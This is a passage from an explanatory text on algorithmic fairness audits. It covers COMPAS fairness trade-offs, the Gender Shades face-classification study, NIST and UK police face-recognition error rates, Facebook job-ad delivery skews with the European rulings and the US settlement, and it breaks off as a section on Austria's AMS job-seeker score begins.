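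Which errors matter most depends partly on what happens to the people the system flags. If the county keeps them in jail, the court has reason to watch the false positive rate. If a high score leads to drug treatment or help finding work, the system's errors harm the people it misses. The same score can serve both purposes, and Northpointe designed COMPAS partly for planning treatment. Other people's interests also count. Chouldechova cites estimates that failing to identify a reoffender costs between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much as a false alarm.

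*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) turns this idea into a method by assigning a cost to each combination of decision and outcome, from the point of view of the person judged, and averaging the costs within each group. Particular choices of these costs produce common group definitions of fairness. If being wrongly flagged costs one unit and every other combination costs zero, the average cost in the worked example is 0.15 for Group 1 and 0.075 for Group 2.

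An egalitarian wants the smallest difference in harm between the groups, while a follower of the philosopher John Rawls wants the least possible harm to the worse-off group. Wrongly flagging another 75 people in Group 2 would satisfy the egalitarian but help no one, and the Rawlsian would see no improvement. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) describes a position between these, prioritarianism, which counts everybody's welfare but gives more weight to the disadvantaged group's. The Rawlsian and prioritarian views avoid a defect of the parity definitions, under which a court can score better by treating one group worse. Both views still require someone to decide how much harm a wrongful month in jail does.

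A court should see the results under several definitions of fairness, whichever one it prefers. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) argues that reporting only one measure can hide the most important trade-off, so it reports several together, along with the loss of accuracy where it can. It also cites research in which adjusting hiring data to equalise the base rates seemed to produce parity, but the researchers still found a disparity of about 10% when they measured it with audit data. For a score like COMPAS, a reasonable minimum would be to report calibration and error rates by race and by sex, since it passed Northpointe's test for one attribute and failed it for the other.

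*Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) observes that, in practice, whoever builds the system often decides which fairness standard to apply. ProPublica criticized COMPAS for failing one standard, and Northpointe defended it by citing another that it met. The Wisconsin court required a warning about racial disparities but did not say which disparities would make a score unfit for use.

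## Face analysis and error rates for dark-skinned women

Most analyses of COMPAS compared Black defendants with white ones, or women with men. Looking at one attribute at a time can miss a group that a system treats far worse than any other. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) made this problem widely known and changed how researchers test face software. It tested three commercial products that label the face in a photograph as male or female, and found that they made most of their mistakes on dark-skinned women.

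### A new set of test faces

Developers usually measure accuracy on a benchmark, a shared collection of labelled photographs. Buolamwini and Gebru examined two benchmarks. Light-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A, a US government collection of public figures, and 86.2% of Adience, a collection for testing gender and age classifiers. Dark-skinned women made up only 4.4% of IJB-A and 7.4% of Adience. Unrepresentative training data can make a model worse for some groups, and an unrepresentative benchmark then hides the problem from the developer.

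The researchers therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. These countries have many women in parliament, and their populations lie towards opposite ends of the range of human skin colour. Most portraits show a person facing the camera in reasonable light, so the test was easy.

Three people, including the researchers Buolamwini and Gebru, labelled each face by gender and skin type, and a dermatologist made the final decision on skin type. They used the six-type Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to judge the risk of skin cancer. The study counts types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. Buolamwini and Gebru preferred skin type to race because racial categories differ between countries and each covers a wide range of skin colours. In the finished set, 21.3% of the faces were darker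 women, 25.0% darker men, 23.3% lighter women and 30.3% lighter men.

### What the overall accuracy concealed

In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese company. These are the shares of each group that the products mislabelled:

| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Everyone** | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| **Women** | 10.7% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
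| **Men** | 2.6% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| **Darker skin** | 12.9% | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| **Lighter skin** | 0.7% | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| **Darker women** | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| **Darker men** | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| **Lighter women** | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| **Lighter men** | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

(The totals for Face++ imply that its error rate for lighter women was nearer 10% than 6%, which doesn't change the ranking.)

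Microsoft's product labeled 93.7% of the faces correctly. Of its roughly 80 mistakes, about 56 were on darker women, who made up only a fifth of the set, and none were on lighter men. On a benchmark with Adience's mix of people, the same error rates for each group would give an overall accuracy of 97.3%, although the product would still mislabel one darker woman in five.

Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether photo quality explained some of the difference in error rates, since the portraits from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting. They looked separately at the 437 South African portraits, which were consistent and included people of both skin groups. Microsoft's product mislabelled 23.8% of the darker women in that set and nobody else.

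The study did not establish the cause. Its authors suspected that darker skin might go together with facial shapes, or ways of presenting as a woman or a man, that were rare in the training data. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018), a follow-up, examined such features, including hair. *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) reports that Muthukumar concluded that skin type itself had very little effect on the classifiers' decisions. If so, brightening the photographs would not fix the problem.

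### Intersectional testing

Intersectional testing means measuring a system's results for combinations of attributes, such as Black women, as well as for each attribute separately. The American legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term "intersectionality" in 1989. One of her examples was a lawsuit by five Black women against General Motors, which had hired no Black women before 1964 and later laid off its newest workers first. The court found no sex discrimination because the company had hired white women before 1964, and it would not let the plaintiffs combine sex and race in one claim.

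A system can look perfectly fair by sex and by race and still treat one combination badly. Suppose 1,100 people apply to the insurer:

| | Applicants | Interviewed | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **White men** | 600 | 160 | 27% |
| **White women** | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| **Black men** | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| **Black women** | 100 | 10 | 10% |

The insurer interviews 30% of men (240 of 800) and 30% of women (90 of 300), as well as 30% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants. The impact ratios by sex and by race are both 1.00, yet a Black woman is a quarter as likely to be interviewed as a white woman or a Black man. The low rate for Black women is offset by the high rate for white women in the comparison by sex, and by the high rate for Black men in the comparison by race.

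### The cost of many small groups

Checking every combination of attributes is the obvious remedy, but it soon produces groups too small to give reliable rates. If the insurer records sex, five ethnic groups, four age bands and whether an applicant has a disability, there are 2 × 5 × 4 × 2 = 80 combinations. With 1,000 applicants, the average group has 12 or 13 people. Suppose everyone has a 30% chance of an interview. The rate among all 1,000 will usually fall within three percentage points of 30%, but in a group of 12 it can be 25 points off. Testing all 80 groups at the usual 5% significance level would produce about four false alarms even if the insurer treated everybody alike.

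Checking only a short list of groups has the opposite problem, because a system can pass on all of them and fail on the combinations. The computer scientist Michael Kearns and colleagues named this "fairness gerrymandering", after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. Their paper, *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017), considers a very large family of groups, such as all those that a simple rule about sensitive attributes can describe. For every group in the family, it limits the quantity

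group's share of all applicants × difference between the group's selection rate and the overall rate

A small group exceeds this limit only if its difference is large, so chance variation in tiny groups causes fewer false alarms. But the weighting also makes it easier to overlook a small group that a system treats very badly. In the table, Black women are 9% of applicants and their rate is 20 points too low, which gives 1.8 points. White men are 55% of applicants and their rate is only 3.3 points too low, which also gives 1.8. The two shortfalls count equally because each amounts to 20 missing interviews.

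The family of groups may be far too large to check one by one. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding an unfair group is equivalent to a known problem in machine learning, finding a rule that predicts somewhat better than guessing. Suppose a system selects 50% of all applicants but only 20% of a group that makes up 10% of them. A rule that predicts rejection for that group and selection for everyone else is right 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An auditor can therefore train an ordinary learning algorithm to predict the system's decisions from sensitive attributes alone. If the resulting rule beats guessing by enough, it describes a group that the system treats differently.

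*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that this search is hard in the worst case but practical with standard methods. Developers can also build the search into training, with one algorithm adjusting the model while another looks for the group with the largest fairness violation. The paper cites experiments in which common repair methods often met fairness requirements for each attribute separately but left substantial violations for combinations of attributes. However, the search can only use recorded attributes, so it could not have found the gap in *Gender Shades* without the skin-type labels.

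### The companies' responses and a second audit

Microsoft, IBM and Face++ all released new versions of their products within seven months of the first audit. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested these three products and added two from companies that the first study had not named, Amazon and Kairos. The first three products' error rates for darker women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's product mislabelled 31.37% of darker women, compared with 8.66% of all the people tested, and Kairos's mislabelled 22.50%, compared with 6.60%.

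The comparison suggests that public criticism caused the improvement, since the two companies that had not been criticized still had error rates like those in the first audit. The evidence is not conclusive, because two companies are a small comparison group and the other three might have been planning upgrades anyway. The photographs were also available for download, so a company could have improved its results on these faces without improving as much on others. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021), which also used a different collection of photographs, found that classifiers from Amazon and Microsoft were still least accurate for African-American women.

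Amazon publicly disputed the second audit, saying that the researchers had used an outdated version of its product and had tested how well it labelled faces, not how well it identified people, which was the use that worried critics of the police. The first objection would apply to almost any outside audit of software that changes every few months. The second is correct about what the audit measured, but it does not excuse misclassifying nearly a third of darker-skinned women.

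### Classification and recognition

A gender classifier assigns the person in a single photograph to a category. Face recognition compares photographs to decide whether they show the same person. A border gate may compare a traveller with the picture in her passport, while police may search for a suspect's face among millions of others. Labelling a woman as a man is therefore a different error from mistaking her for someone else. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face software, complains in its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* that press coverage often confuses the two tasks.

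All three products in *Gender Shades* had only two gender labels, female and male. Buolamwini and Gebru criticised this as a "reductionist view of gender" that leaves out transgender identities, and noted that the companies did not say whether the labels referred to gender identity or biological sex. Software with only these labels always misclassifies people who are neither men nor women. It classifies a transgender woman correctly only if her face is similar enough to the faces labelled female in its training data.

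Benchmarks with the same two labels can't reveal these errors. The researchers also had to use binary labels, which they assigned based on each politician's name, title and appearance, so their error rates measure how often the classifiers disagreed with other people's perception of a politician's gender. More varied training data may reduce errors for dark-skinned women, but not for people whom neither label fits. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw its gender classifier.

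### False matches in the American tests

A recognition algorithm gives each pair of photographs a similarity score, and the operator chooses a threshold above which a pair counts as a match. The false match rate (FMR) is how often photographs of two different people score above it. A search compares one face with everyone in a database, so even a tiny rate can matter. If the database has N photographs and the comparisons are independent,

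chance of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

which is close to N × FMR when that number is small. NIST gives the example of a database of 20,000 women and 80,000 men, with a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 between women and 1 in 10 million between men. A search for a woman who is not in the database will wrongly return somebody about 18% of the time, compared with 0.8% for a man, even though the database contains four times as many men.

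In December 2025, NIST described its latest tests of searches, which used photographs of people born in eastern Europe, West Africa, South Asia and East Asia. It set each algorithm's threshold so that one in 500 searches for eastern European women who were not in the database returned a false match. In the examples it highlights, the rate was about 19 times higher for West African women and about 200 times higher for East Asian women. With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of eastern European women. Part of the difference between the East Asian and West African rates comes from the database, which held nearly nine times as many East Asian women, so there were more chances of a false match.

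Comparing pairs of people of the same sex, age group and country avoids that complication. In the talk *Face Recognition*, NIST scientist Grother (2026) reports that an algorithm from 2023, at one fixed threshold, falsely matched about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35 and about 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65.

NIST considers the leading algorithms very accurate, but generally finds more false matches among women, African and Asian people, and the very young and old. It reported a similar pattern in 2019 after testing algorithms on 18.27 million images. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that false matches occur even in excellent portraits because some groups' scores are higher overall, whereas poor lighting mostly causes an algorithm to miss true matches. Scores can be higher for a group when the training data include too few of its faces. Grother supports this explanation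 by noting that some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates for Chinese faces.

### The British police database

In December 2025 the British government published a test of the software that police use to search the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photographs. Police submit a picture of an unknown suspect, such as one from a security camera, and the software returns the most similar faces. A false match therefore harms someone in the database who resembles the suspect.

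The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports how its scientists tested the software, version 5.5 of a product by the German company Cognitec. They photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of women and men and of Asian, Black and white people. With no threshold, the correct person came first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The scientists also ran 3,914 searches for volunteers whose photographs they had left out of the database. With a threshold of 0.8, these shares of the searches returned a false match:

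| Group | False matches |
|---|---|
| **Men** | 1.5% |
| **Women** | 3.8% |
| **White people** | 0.04% |
| **Asian people** | 4.0% |
| **Black people** | 5.5% |
| **Black men** | 0.4% |
| **Black women** | 9.9% |

The figure for Black people as a whole comes almost entirely from Black women, whose rate was about 25 times that of Black men. The exact figure is uncertain because the test included only 60 Black women and searched for each several times, so a few women with lookalikes in the database could have raised it considerably.

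At a threshold of 0.9 there were no false matches, but the software found only 91.9% of the people who were in the database. It found 98% of Asian, 91% of white and 87% of Black people, so it still would not meet equalized odds. Real searches may produce false matches even at this threshold, because the police database is about 100 times larger than the test database. If the software compares faces independently, the chance of a false match grows roughly in proportion to the size of the database.

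### What the police and government did

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police leaders had known about the bias since September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The council reversed the decision the following month because forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that produced possible matches had fallen from 56% to 14%.

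That fall does not measure how many useful leads the police lost. Some of the missing results must have been the wrong people. But security-camera pictures are often much worse than the laboratory's photographs, so a high threshold probably also excluded many genuine matches. The police had a real reason to object, but they chose to recover those matches by accepting more false ones, and the burden of the false matches fell mainly on women and ethnic minorities.

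The Home Office, which is responsible for policing, and the chiefs' council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey the current threshold. It was probably below 0.9, because the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports an over 99% chance of finding a person who is in the database at the setting police use, well above the laboratory's result for 0.9. The *Summary* says the bias occurs "in a limited set of circumstances" and describes human checks as the main safeguard. A trained operator and then an investigator must review each possible match and look for other evidence. Police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but nobody knows how many people they had questioned by mistake.

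The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, learned of the bias only in the week before publication. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called this disappointing and asked the government for urgent clarity. The APCC, which represents the elected commissioners who oversee local forces, objected that police had used the technology "without adequate safeguards in place". Cognitec told Biometric Update that later versions of its software had much less bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*).

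The government had already bought a replacement from Idemia. The laboratory also tested the replacement, and the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports that it can search accurately at settings with no significant differences between groups. Ministers also asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces used the existing system. In November 2026 the government announced tougher safeguards and an independent watchdog in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

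The inspectors published their findings a week later. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, they found that the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. They also found weaknesses in the human checks. Some investigators did not know that a match was a lead, not evidence, and in a small number of cases officers had relied too heavily on matches and taken "inappropriate investigative action".

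## Job advertisements on Facebook

Platforms such as Facebook, Google and LinkedIn decide which of their users see each advertisement. Since 2015, several audits have found that job advertisements reached mostly men or mostly women even though the advertiser had not asked for this. A woman who is never shown a job advertisement does not know she missed it, and the employer who paid for it may not know either. Most of the auditors needed no help from the platforms, because anyone can buy an advertisement and read the report on who saw it.

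### How an advertisement reaches a person

*Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) divides the process into two steps. First, the advertiser writes the advertisement, sets a budget, and chooses an objective and a target audience, such as adults in North Carolina. The objective "reach" means showing the advertisement to as many people as possible, and "conversion" means finding people who are likely to take an action, such as applying.

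The platform then delivers the advertisement. Whenever somebody in the target audience opens the site, the platform runs an automatic auction among the advertisers who want to reach that person. The highest bidder doesn't always win, because the platform also uses secret formulas to give each advertisement a relevance score, which depends on its estimate of how likely the person is to respond.

Suppose the insurer wants to hire people to inspect damaged cars. It offers $2 for each click, and the platform multiplies this by the predicted chance of a click. If the platform predicts that 3% of men and 2% of women will click, the advertisement is worth 6 cents in an auction for a man's attention and 4 cents in one for a woman's. If the best rival advertisement is always worth 5 cents, every man sees the insurer's advertisement and no woman does. In practice, rival bids vary, and if the best one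 is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10 cents, the insurer wins 60% of the auctions for men and 40% of those for women.

Prices can have the same effect when the predictions are equal. Suppose the insurer's advertisement is worth 5 cents for everybody, but shops compete harder for women's attention, so the best rival bid lies between 0 and 10 cents for men and between 0 and 12 cents for women. The insurer then wins 50% of the auctions for men and 42% for women, and reaches 20% more men than women.

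A skew can also arise because more men were online that day or because the advertiser targeted men. An auditor has to rule out the other explanations before attributing the skew to the platform's algorithm.

### From Google to Facebook

In *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (2015), Datta, Tschantz and Datta used software to simulate 1,000 people browsing the web. They set the gender in Google's advertising settings to male for half of them and female for the other half, sent them all to the same job websites, and recorded the advertisements Google showed them on a news site. A career-coaching service's advertisement for jobs paying over $200,000 appeared 1,852 times to the simulated men and 318 times to the simulated women. Because the simulated users otherwise behaved alike, the gender setting must have caused the difference. But the researchers could not tell whether the coaching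 service had targeted men, other advertisers had outbid it for women, or Google's algorithm had predicted that men would be more interested.

Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, ruled out the first of these possibilities by placing the advertisement themselves. Their advertisement promoted careers in science and technology and ran on Facebook in 191 countries, targeting both men and women. Over 20% more men than women saw it. Women who saw it were, if anything, more likely than men to click, so a lack of interest could not explain the gap. Lambrecht and Tucker traced the gap to price, because advertisers pay more to reach women, especially young women, and a system that buys the cheapest views will show the advertisement to more men.

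This explanation does not depend on anyone's views about women in science. The employer also has no easy remedy. The simplest would be a second campaign for women only, but Meta, Facebook's owner, does not let advertisers target job advertisements by gender in the United States, Canada and most of Europe.

Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through Optimization*, then showed that Facebook's own predictions also skew who sees an advertisement. They ran advertisements for different jobs at the same time, with the same target audience and budget, so that all faced the same competition. Their advertisements for lumber industry jobs reached an audience that was 90% male, and those for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female. The researchers also made the pictures in some advertisements almost completely transparent, so that people saw a blank space but software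 could still read the image. Facebook still delivered these advertisements according to the usual stereotypes. Users could not have been reacting to pictures they could not see, so Facebook must have been predicting their reactions from the images.

The German organisation AlgorithmWatch repeated the test in Europe in 2020. In Germany, Facebook showed the advertisement for truck drivers to 4,864 men and 386 women, and the one for childcare workers to 258 men and 6,456 women.

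### Pairs of similar jobs

Facebook had a possible answer to all this. More men than women have worked in forestry, so an algorithm that looked for people with suitable experience would show a lumber job mostly to men. Imana and colleagues designed their audit to exclude that explanation. They advertised real vacancies in pairs that required similar qualifications, at employers or in industries with different proportions of women:

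| Job | More men | More women |
|---|---|---|
| **Delivery driver** | Domino's: 98% of drivers are men | Instacart: over 50% of drivers are women |
| **Software engineer** | Nvidia: 19% of all employees are women | Netflix: 35% of technical staff are women |
| **Sales associate** | Leith Automotive: women are 17.9% of sales staff in car dealerships | Reeds Jewelers: women are 62% of sales staff in jewellery stores |

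Delivering pizza and delivering groceries require the same qualifications, so if an algorithm considers only qualifications, the two advertisements in a pair should reach about the same proportion of women. The audience doesn't have to contain equal numbers of men and women, because any imbalance affects both advertisements.

Facebook reports how many men and women saw an advertisement. LinkedIn reports viewers' locations, job titles, industries and companies, but not their sex, so the researchers inferred it using North Carolina's public voter records. They divided the state's counties into two halves and uploaded the names of men from one half and women from the other. A viewer's county then showed whether the viewer was a man or a woman. In some runs they swapped the halves. They spent up to $50 on each advertisement and tested each pair three times on each platform, in February 2021.

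To decide whether a difference could be due to chance, they calculated

Z = (s₁ − s₂) / √( s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

where s₁ and s₂ are the shares of women among the viewers of the two advertisements, s is the share among all viewers, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of viewers. A value beyond 1.96 in either direction would occur by chance about one time in 20. In one LinkedIn test, 232 of 426 viewers of the Instacart advertisement were women (54.5%), compared with 233 of 474 for Domino's (49.2%). This gives Z = 1.59, which is not significant.

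On Facebook, all nine comparisons showed a significant skew. In each pair, the advertisement from the employer or industry with more women reached a larger share of women than the other advertisement. For sales jobs, Z was at least 11. On LinkedIn, eight of the nine comparisons showed no significant skew, and the ninth was barely significant. Even if LinkedIn's delivery had no skew, nine tests would produce at least one false positive 37% of the time.

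The finding about Facebook is strong, but the one about LinkedIn is weaker because the samples were small. The Instacart figures are compatible with both no gap and a gap of almost 12 percentage points. LinkedIn also hides locations where very few people saw an advertisement, so the sex of 31% to 44% of viewers was unknown in one set of tests. LinkedIn is clearly less skewed than Facebook by this measure, but the audit doesn't prove that LinkedIn has no skew.

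### What the comparison adds in law

A platform could defend a skewed audience by showing that it reflects qualifications the job really requires, as the insurer could with its adjuster's licence. The pairs take this defence away, at least for the jobs tested. (Imana and colleagues connect the point with the exception in Title VII for a "bona fide occupational qualification". Courts apply that exception narrowly, to jobs for which being a man or a woman is itself necessary, such as some acting roles.)

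It is also unsettled whether Title VII covers advertising platforms at all, and whether Section 230, the US law that protects websites from liability for what others publish on them, protects a platform that distributes a lawful advertisement unevenly. A platform can argue that the advertiser asked for people likely to apply and got them. The researchers therefore repeated the Facebook tests with the "reach" objective, under which the advertiser makes no such request. The gaps shrank, but at least two of the three tests for each type of job still showed a significant skew. Employers can reduce the skew by choosing "reach", but the remaining skew comes from Facebook.

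The same team used paired advertisements again in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024). They matched for-profit colleges, some of which have a record of misleading students, with public universities, and found that Meta showed the for-profit colleges' advertisements to relatively more Black users. Here the harm comes from being shown the advertisement, rather than from missing it as with job advertisements.

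### Global Witness's tests and the Dutch ruling

Academic audits had little effect in Europe until campaigners turned similar evidence into complaints. In 2022 and 2023 the campaign group Global Witness paid to advertise real vacancies on Facebook in the Netherlands, France, Britain, Ireland, India and South Africa. It took the vacancies from the job site Indeed and used neutral wording and pictures. According to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, 90.9% of the people who saw advertisements for jobs such as mechanic were men, and 78.6% of those who saw advertisements for jobs such as preschool teacher were women. Prakken d'Oliveira's *Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann file discrimination complaint against Meta*, published by the complainants' lawyers, reports more extreme results for some jobs, with women making up 97%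 of the audience for receptionist advertisements and men 96% of the audience for mechanic advertisements.

Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights organisation, took these results to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. On February 18, 2025, in opinion 2025-17, the Institute found that Meta's Irish subsidiary, which runs Facebook's advertising in Europe, had indirectly discriminated against Dutch users by gender.

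The ruling depends on the burden of proof under European equality law. Complainants need only establish facts that make discrimination likely. The other side then has to prove that it did not discriminate or had a good reason for the practice. As Prakken d'Oliveira explain, the Institute treated showing job advertisements as a service, so equal treatment law applied to Meta as the provider. It accepted that Global Witness's tests created a presumption of indirect discrimination and found that Meta had not rebutted it. Meta acknowledged that gender could be one of the algorithm's data points but did not disprove that this could promote stereotyping.

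The tests alone would not have been enough if the complainants had needed to prove why the skew occurred. Global Witness did not pair jobs with similar requirements, so its results don't separate stereotyping from differences in experience or in the price of reaching women. The shifted burden of proof makes up for this, because Meta has the click records, the model and the auction data, and could have shown that its algorithm selected for experience if that was the explanation.

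The Institute also held that Meta has a duty of care to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and to neutralise any it finds. This duty extends beyond any particular set of advertisements, because a company that has never checked for a skew breaches it, whatever the skew's cause.

The complaint also covered age. Berty Bannor, a lawyer at Bureau Clara Wichmann, said in an October 2026 interview with Anadolu Agency (*Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*) that the advertisements had reached some age groups more than others, but that the Institute did not find age discrimination. According to Bannor, Meta acknowledged at the hearing that the algorithm used age, gender, interests and location. The different result for age may reflect a gap in Dutch law, which prohibits age discrimination in employment but not in services generally. European law also allows some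 justifications for treating people differently by age that it does not allow for sex.

### The French ruling

France's Défenseur des droits, an independent public authority that handles discrimination complaints, reached a similar conclusion on October 10, 2025. Digital Watch's *Meta rejects French ruling over gender bias in Facebook job ads* names the complainants as Global Witness and two women's groups, Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures. In their tests, women were 94% of the people who saw an advertisement for a childcare job, and men were 85% of those who saw one for a pilot's job.

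Défenseur des droits' *Rapport annuel d'activité 2025* (2026), which describes the case without naming Meta, explains that French law allows statistics and sociological studies to support a presumption of discrimination. The authority found that these results supported one. Men and women each lose opportunities in jobs held mostly by the other sex, but women may lose more because the jobs held mostly by men may pay more. The authority gave the platform three months to make sure its job advertisements were not discriminatory.

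The decision states that Facebook's system "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender", in the translation quoted by HCAMag's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*, and classifies this as indirect discrimination. This is odd because the quoted words describe direct discrimination. Meta conceded in the Dutch case that Facebook's algorithm may use gender to decide who sees a job. If it does, a future complainant could argue for direct discrimination, which is much harder for Meta to justify. The complainant would probably need to show that gender affected the result, and only Meta could easily test that.

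### Legal force and what has followed

Neither ruling is binding. Dotto reports in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* that a Dutch court would have to consider the Institute's findings if the case went further. Anton Ekker, a Dutch lawyer, told Dotto that the ruling could also lead to fines by the data protection regulator or orders to change the algorithm. In France, if a company ignores a recommendation, the Défenseur des droits can issue a formal injunction with a deadline and then publish a special report naming the company.

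Meta disputed the Dutch body's jurisdiction throughout the proceedings and declined to comment on the ruling. It rejected the French decision in November 2025, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). Its main public defence in the earlier dispute was that it does not allow employers to target job advertisements by gender. This is true in the countries concerned, but it does not address the complaint, because Global Witness had not targeted anyone by gender and the skew arose after the targeting was set.

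The French deadline passed in January 2026. The authority's annual report, published that April, mentions neither compliance nor an injunction in its account of the case, and neither ruling is known to have led to a fine or a court order. When Bannor discussed the Dutch decision in October 2026, its value was still mainly as a precedent. Bannor described it as the first time a large technology company had to answer for itself in Europe under a country's equal treatment law. (In a separate American case, which concerns layoffs and not advertising, 26 Meta employees allege that the company used AI to target people who had taken medical or parental leave, as reported by Mion (2026), in *Meta employees sue on allegations company used AI to target workers*.)

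### Does the system only follow users' interests?

When Global Witness complained to British regulators, Facebook replied that its system tries to show people the advertisements "they will be most interested in". This defence has some merit. An employer with $50 to spend gets more applicants if the platform avoids people who would never apply, and most users would rather see jobs that suit them. The paired audit does not refute the defence, because the audit controlled for qualifications but not for interest, and women may prefer delivering groceries to delivering pizza.

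But the auction can exaggerate a difference in interest. In the example of the insurer's advertisement for people to inspect damaged cars, if the platform's predictions are right, 30 of 1,000 men and 20 of 1,000 women would click on it, so women are 40% of the interested people. The insurer wins 60% of the auctions for men and 40% of those for women, so 18 of the interested men and eight of the interested women see the advertisement. Women are therefore only 31% of the interested people who see it. An interested woman has a 40% chance of seeing the advertisement, while an equally interested man has a 60% chance, which violates equal opportunity as Hardt and his co-authors define it.

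This happens because the platform in the example predicts each woman's interest from the average among women. A platform that could identify the 50 interested people individually would avoid the problem. Real systems use far more information than a person's sex, so they should fall between these extremes. The test with invisible pictures suggests that Facebook's system still relied heavily on stereotypes in 2019.

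The defence fails for the science-career advertisement, which women were less likely to see even though they were at least as likely as men to click on it. It also depends on interest existing before the advertisement appears, but people often apply for jobs they had not considered until they saw them advertised. If few women see advertisements for mechanics, few will click on them, and the platform's records will seem to show that women aren't interested.

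Using predicted interest to decide who sees a job advertisement could be unlawful even if the predictions were accurate. An employer who gave a vacancy notice only to men could not defend this by showing that men were more likely to reply. In Europe, Meta would have to show that favouring the people most likely to click serves a legitimate aim and that no less discriminatory method would achieve it. The second point would be difficult to prove, because Meta already uses a less discriminatory method in the United States.

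### The American settlement

American civil rights groups first challenged ad targeting. Under a 2019 settlement with several of them, Facebook stopped advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit advertisements by age, gender or ZIP code in the United States, and it later extended the restrictions to Canada and Europe. It also replaced a tool that finds people similar to an advertiser's existing customers with a version that did not use age or gender, an approach known as fairness through unawareness. *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (2022) tested the new version and found that its audiences were about as skewed as the old version's, because the remaining data contained proxies.

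In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta over housing advertisements and settled the case at once. Meta agreed to abandon the tool, build a new system to even out delivery, and pay a civil penalty of $115,054, a trivial sum for a company of its size. Once enough people have seen an advertisement, the system compares them, as a group, with everyone who was eligible to see it. If the two groups differ by sex or estimated race, the system changes how the advertisement competes in later auctions to reduce the difference.

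The parties agreed that, by the end of 2023, the eligible and actual audiences would differ by no more than ten percentage points by sex for 91.7% of housing advertisements, and by estimated race or ethnicity for 81%. An outside reviewer checked the results. To stay within this limit when half the eligible people are women, at least 40% of an advertisement's views must go to women. This is close to demographic parity and does not adjust for differences in interest. Global Witness's mechanic advertisements, whose audience was 91% male, would have exceeded the limit by about 30 points.

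Meta has since changed its delivery of job and credit advertisements in the United States as well. Verfassungsblog (2022) pointed out that the settlement's measures would apply only in the United States and urged European regulators to treat the settlement as a wake-up call. Rosie Sharpe of Global Witness told Dotto it was "outrageous" that Meta had not made the same changes everywhere. The European rulings establish a violation but set no target. The American settlement does set one, although no court had found that Meta broke the law.

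*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the system does reduce the differences, but that advertisers paid more for each person they reached, so the same budget reached fewer people. The terms of the settlement also allow Meta to meet the target by levelling down, which means showing an advertisement to fewer people in the overrepresented group. Suppose 700 men and 300 women see an advertisement aimed equally at both. Meta could comply by showing it to 450 men and the same 300 women, which would raise the women's share to 40%. The evaluation proposed a simpler method that reached more people in every group at a lower cost, so the loss seems avoidable. A regulator who copied the American model could prevent levelling down by also setting a minimum number of people to be reached in each group. The American court's supervision of Meta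 was due to end on June 27, 2026.

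## Austria's job-seeker score and gender as an input

The AMAS system of Austria's Public Employment Service (AMS, from its German initials), often called the "AMS algorithm", predicted how likely an unemployed person was to find work. The formula that AMS released in 2018 subtracted 0.14 points from every woman's total. Meta, by contrast, has not disclosed how much gender counts in determining which Facebook users see a job advertisement.

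Bachberger-Strolz writes in *Profiling, Targeting, Algorithmen, künstliche Intelligenz* that the idea dates from about 2015, when unemployment was growing faster than the budget for helping the unemployed. AMS began testing the system in November 2018 and planned to require its caseworkers to use it from January 2021.

### How the score worked

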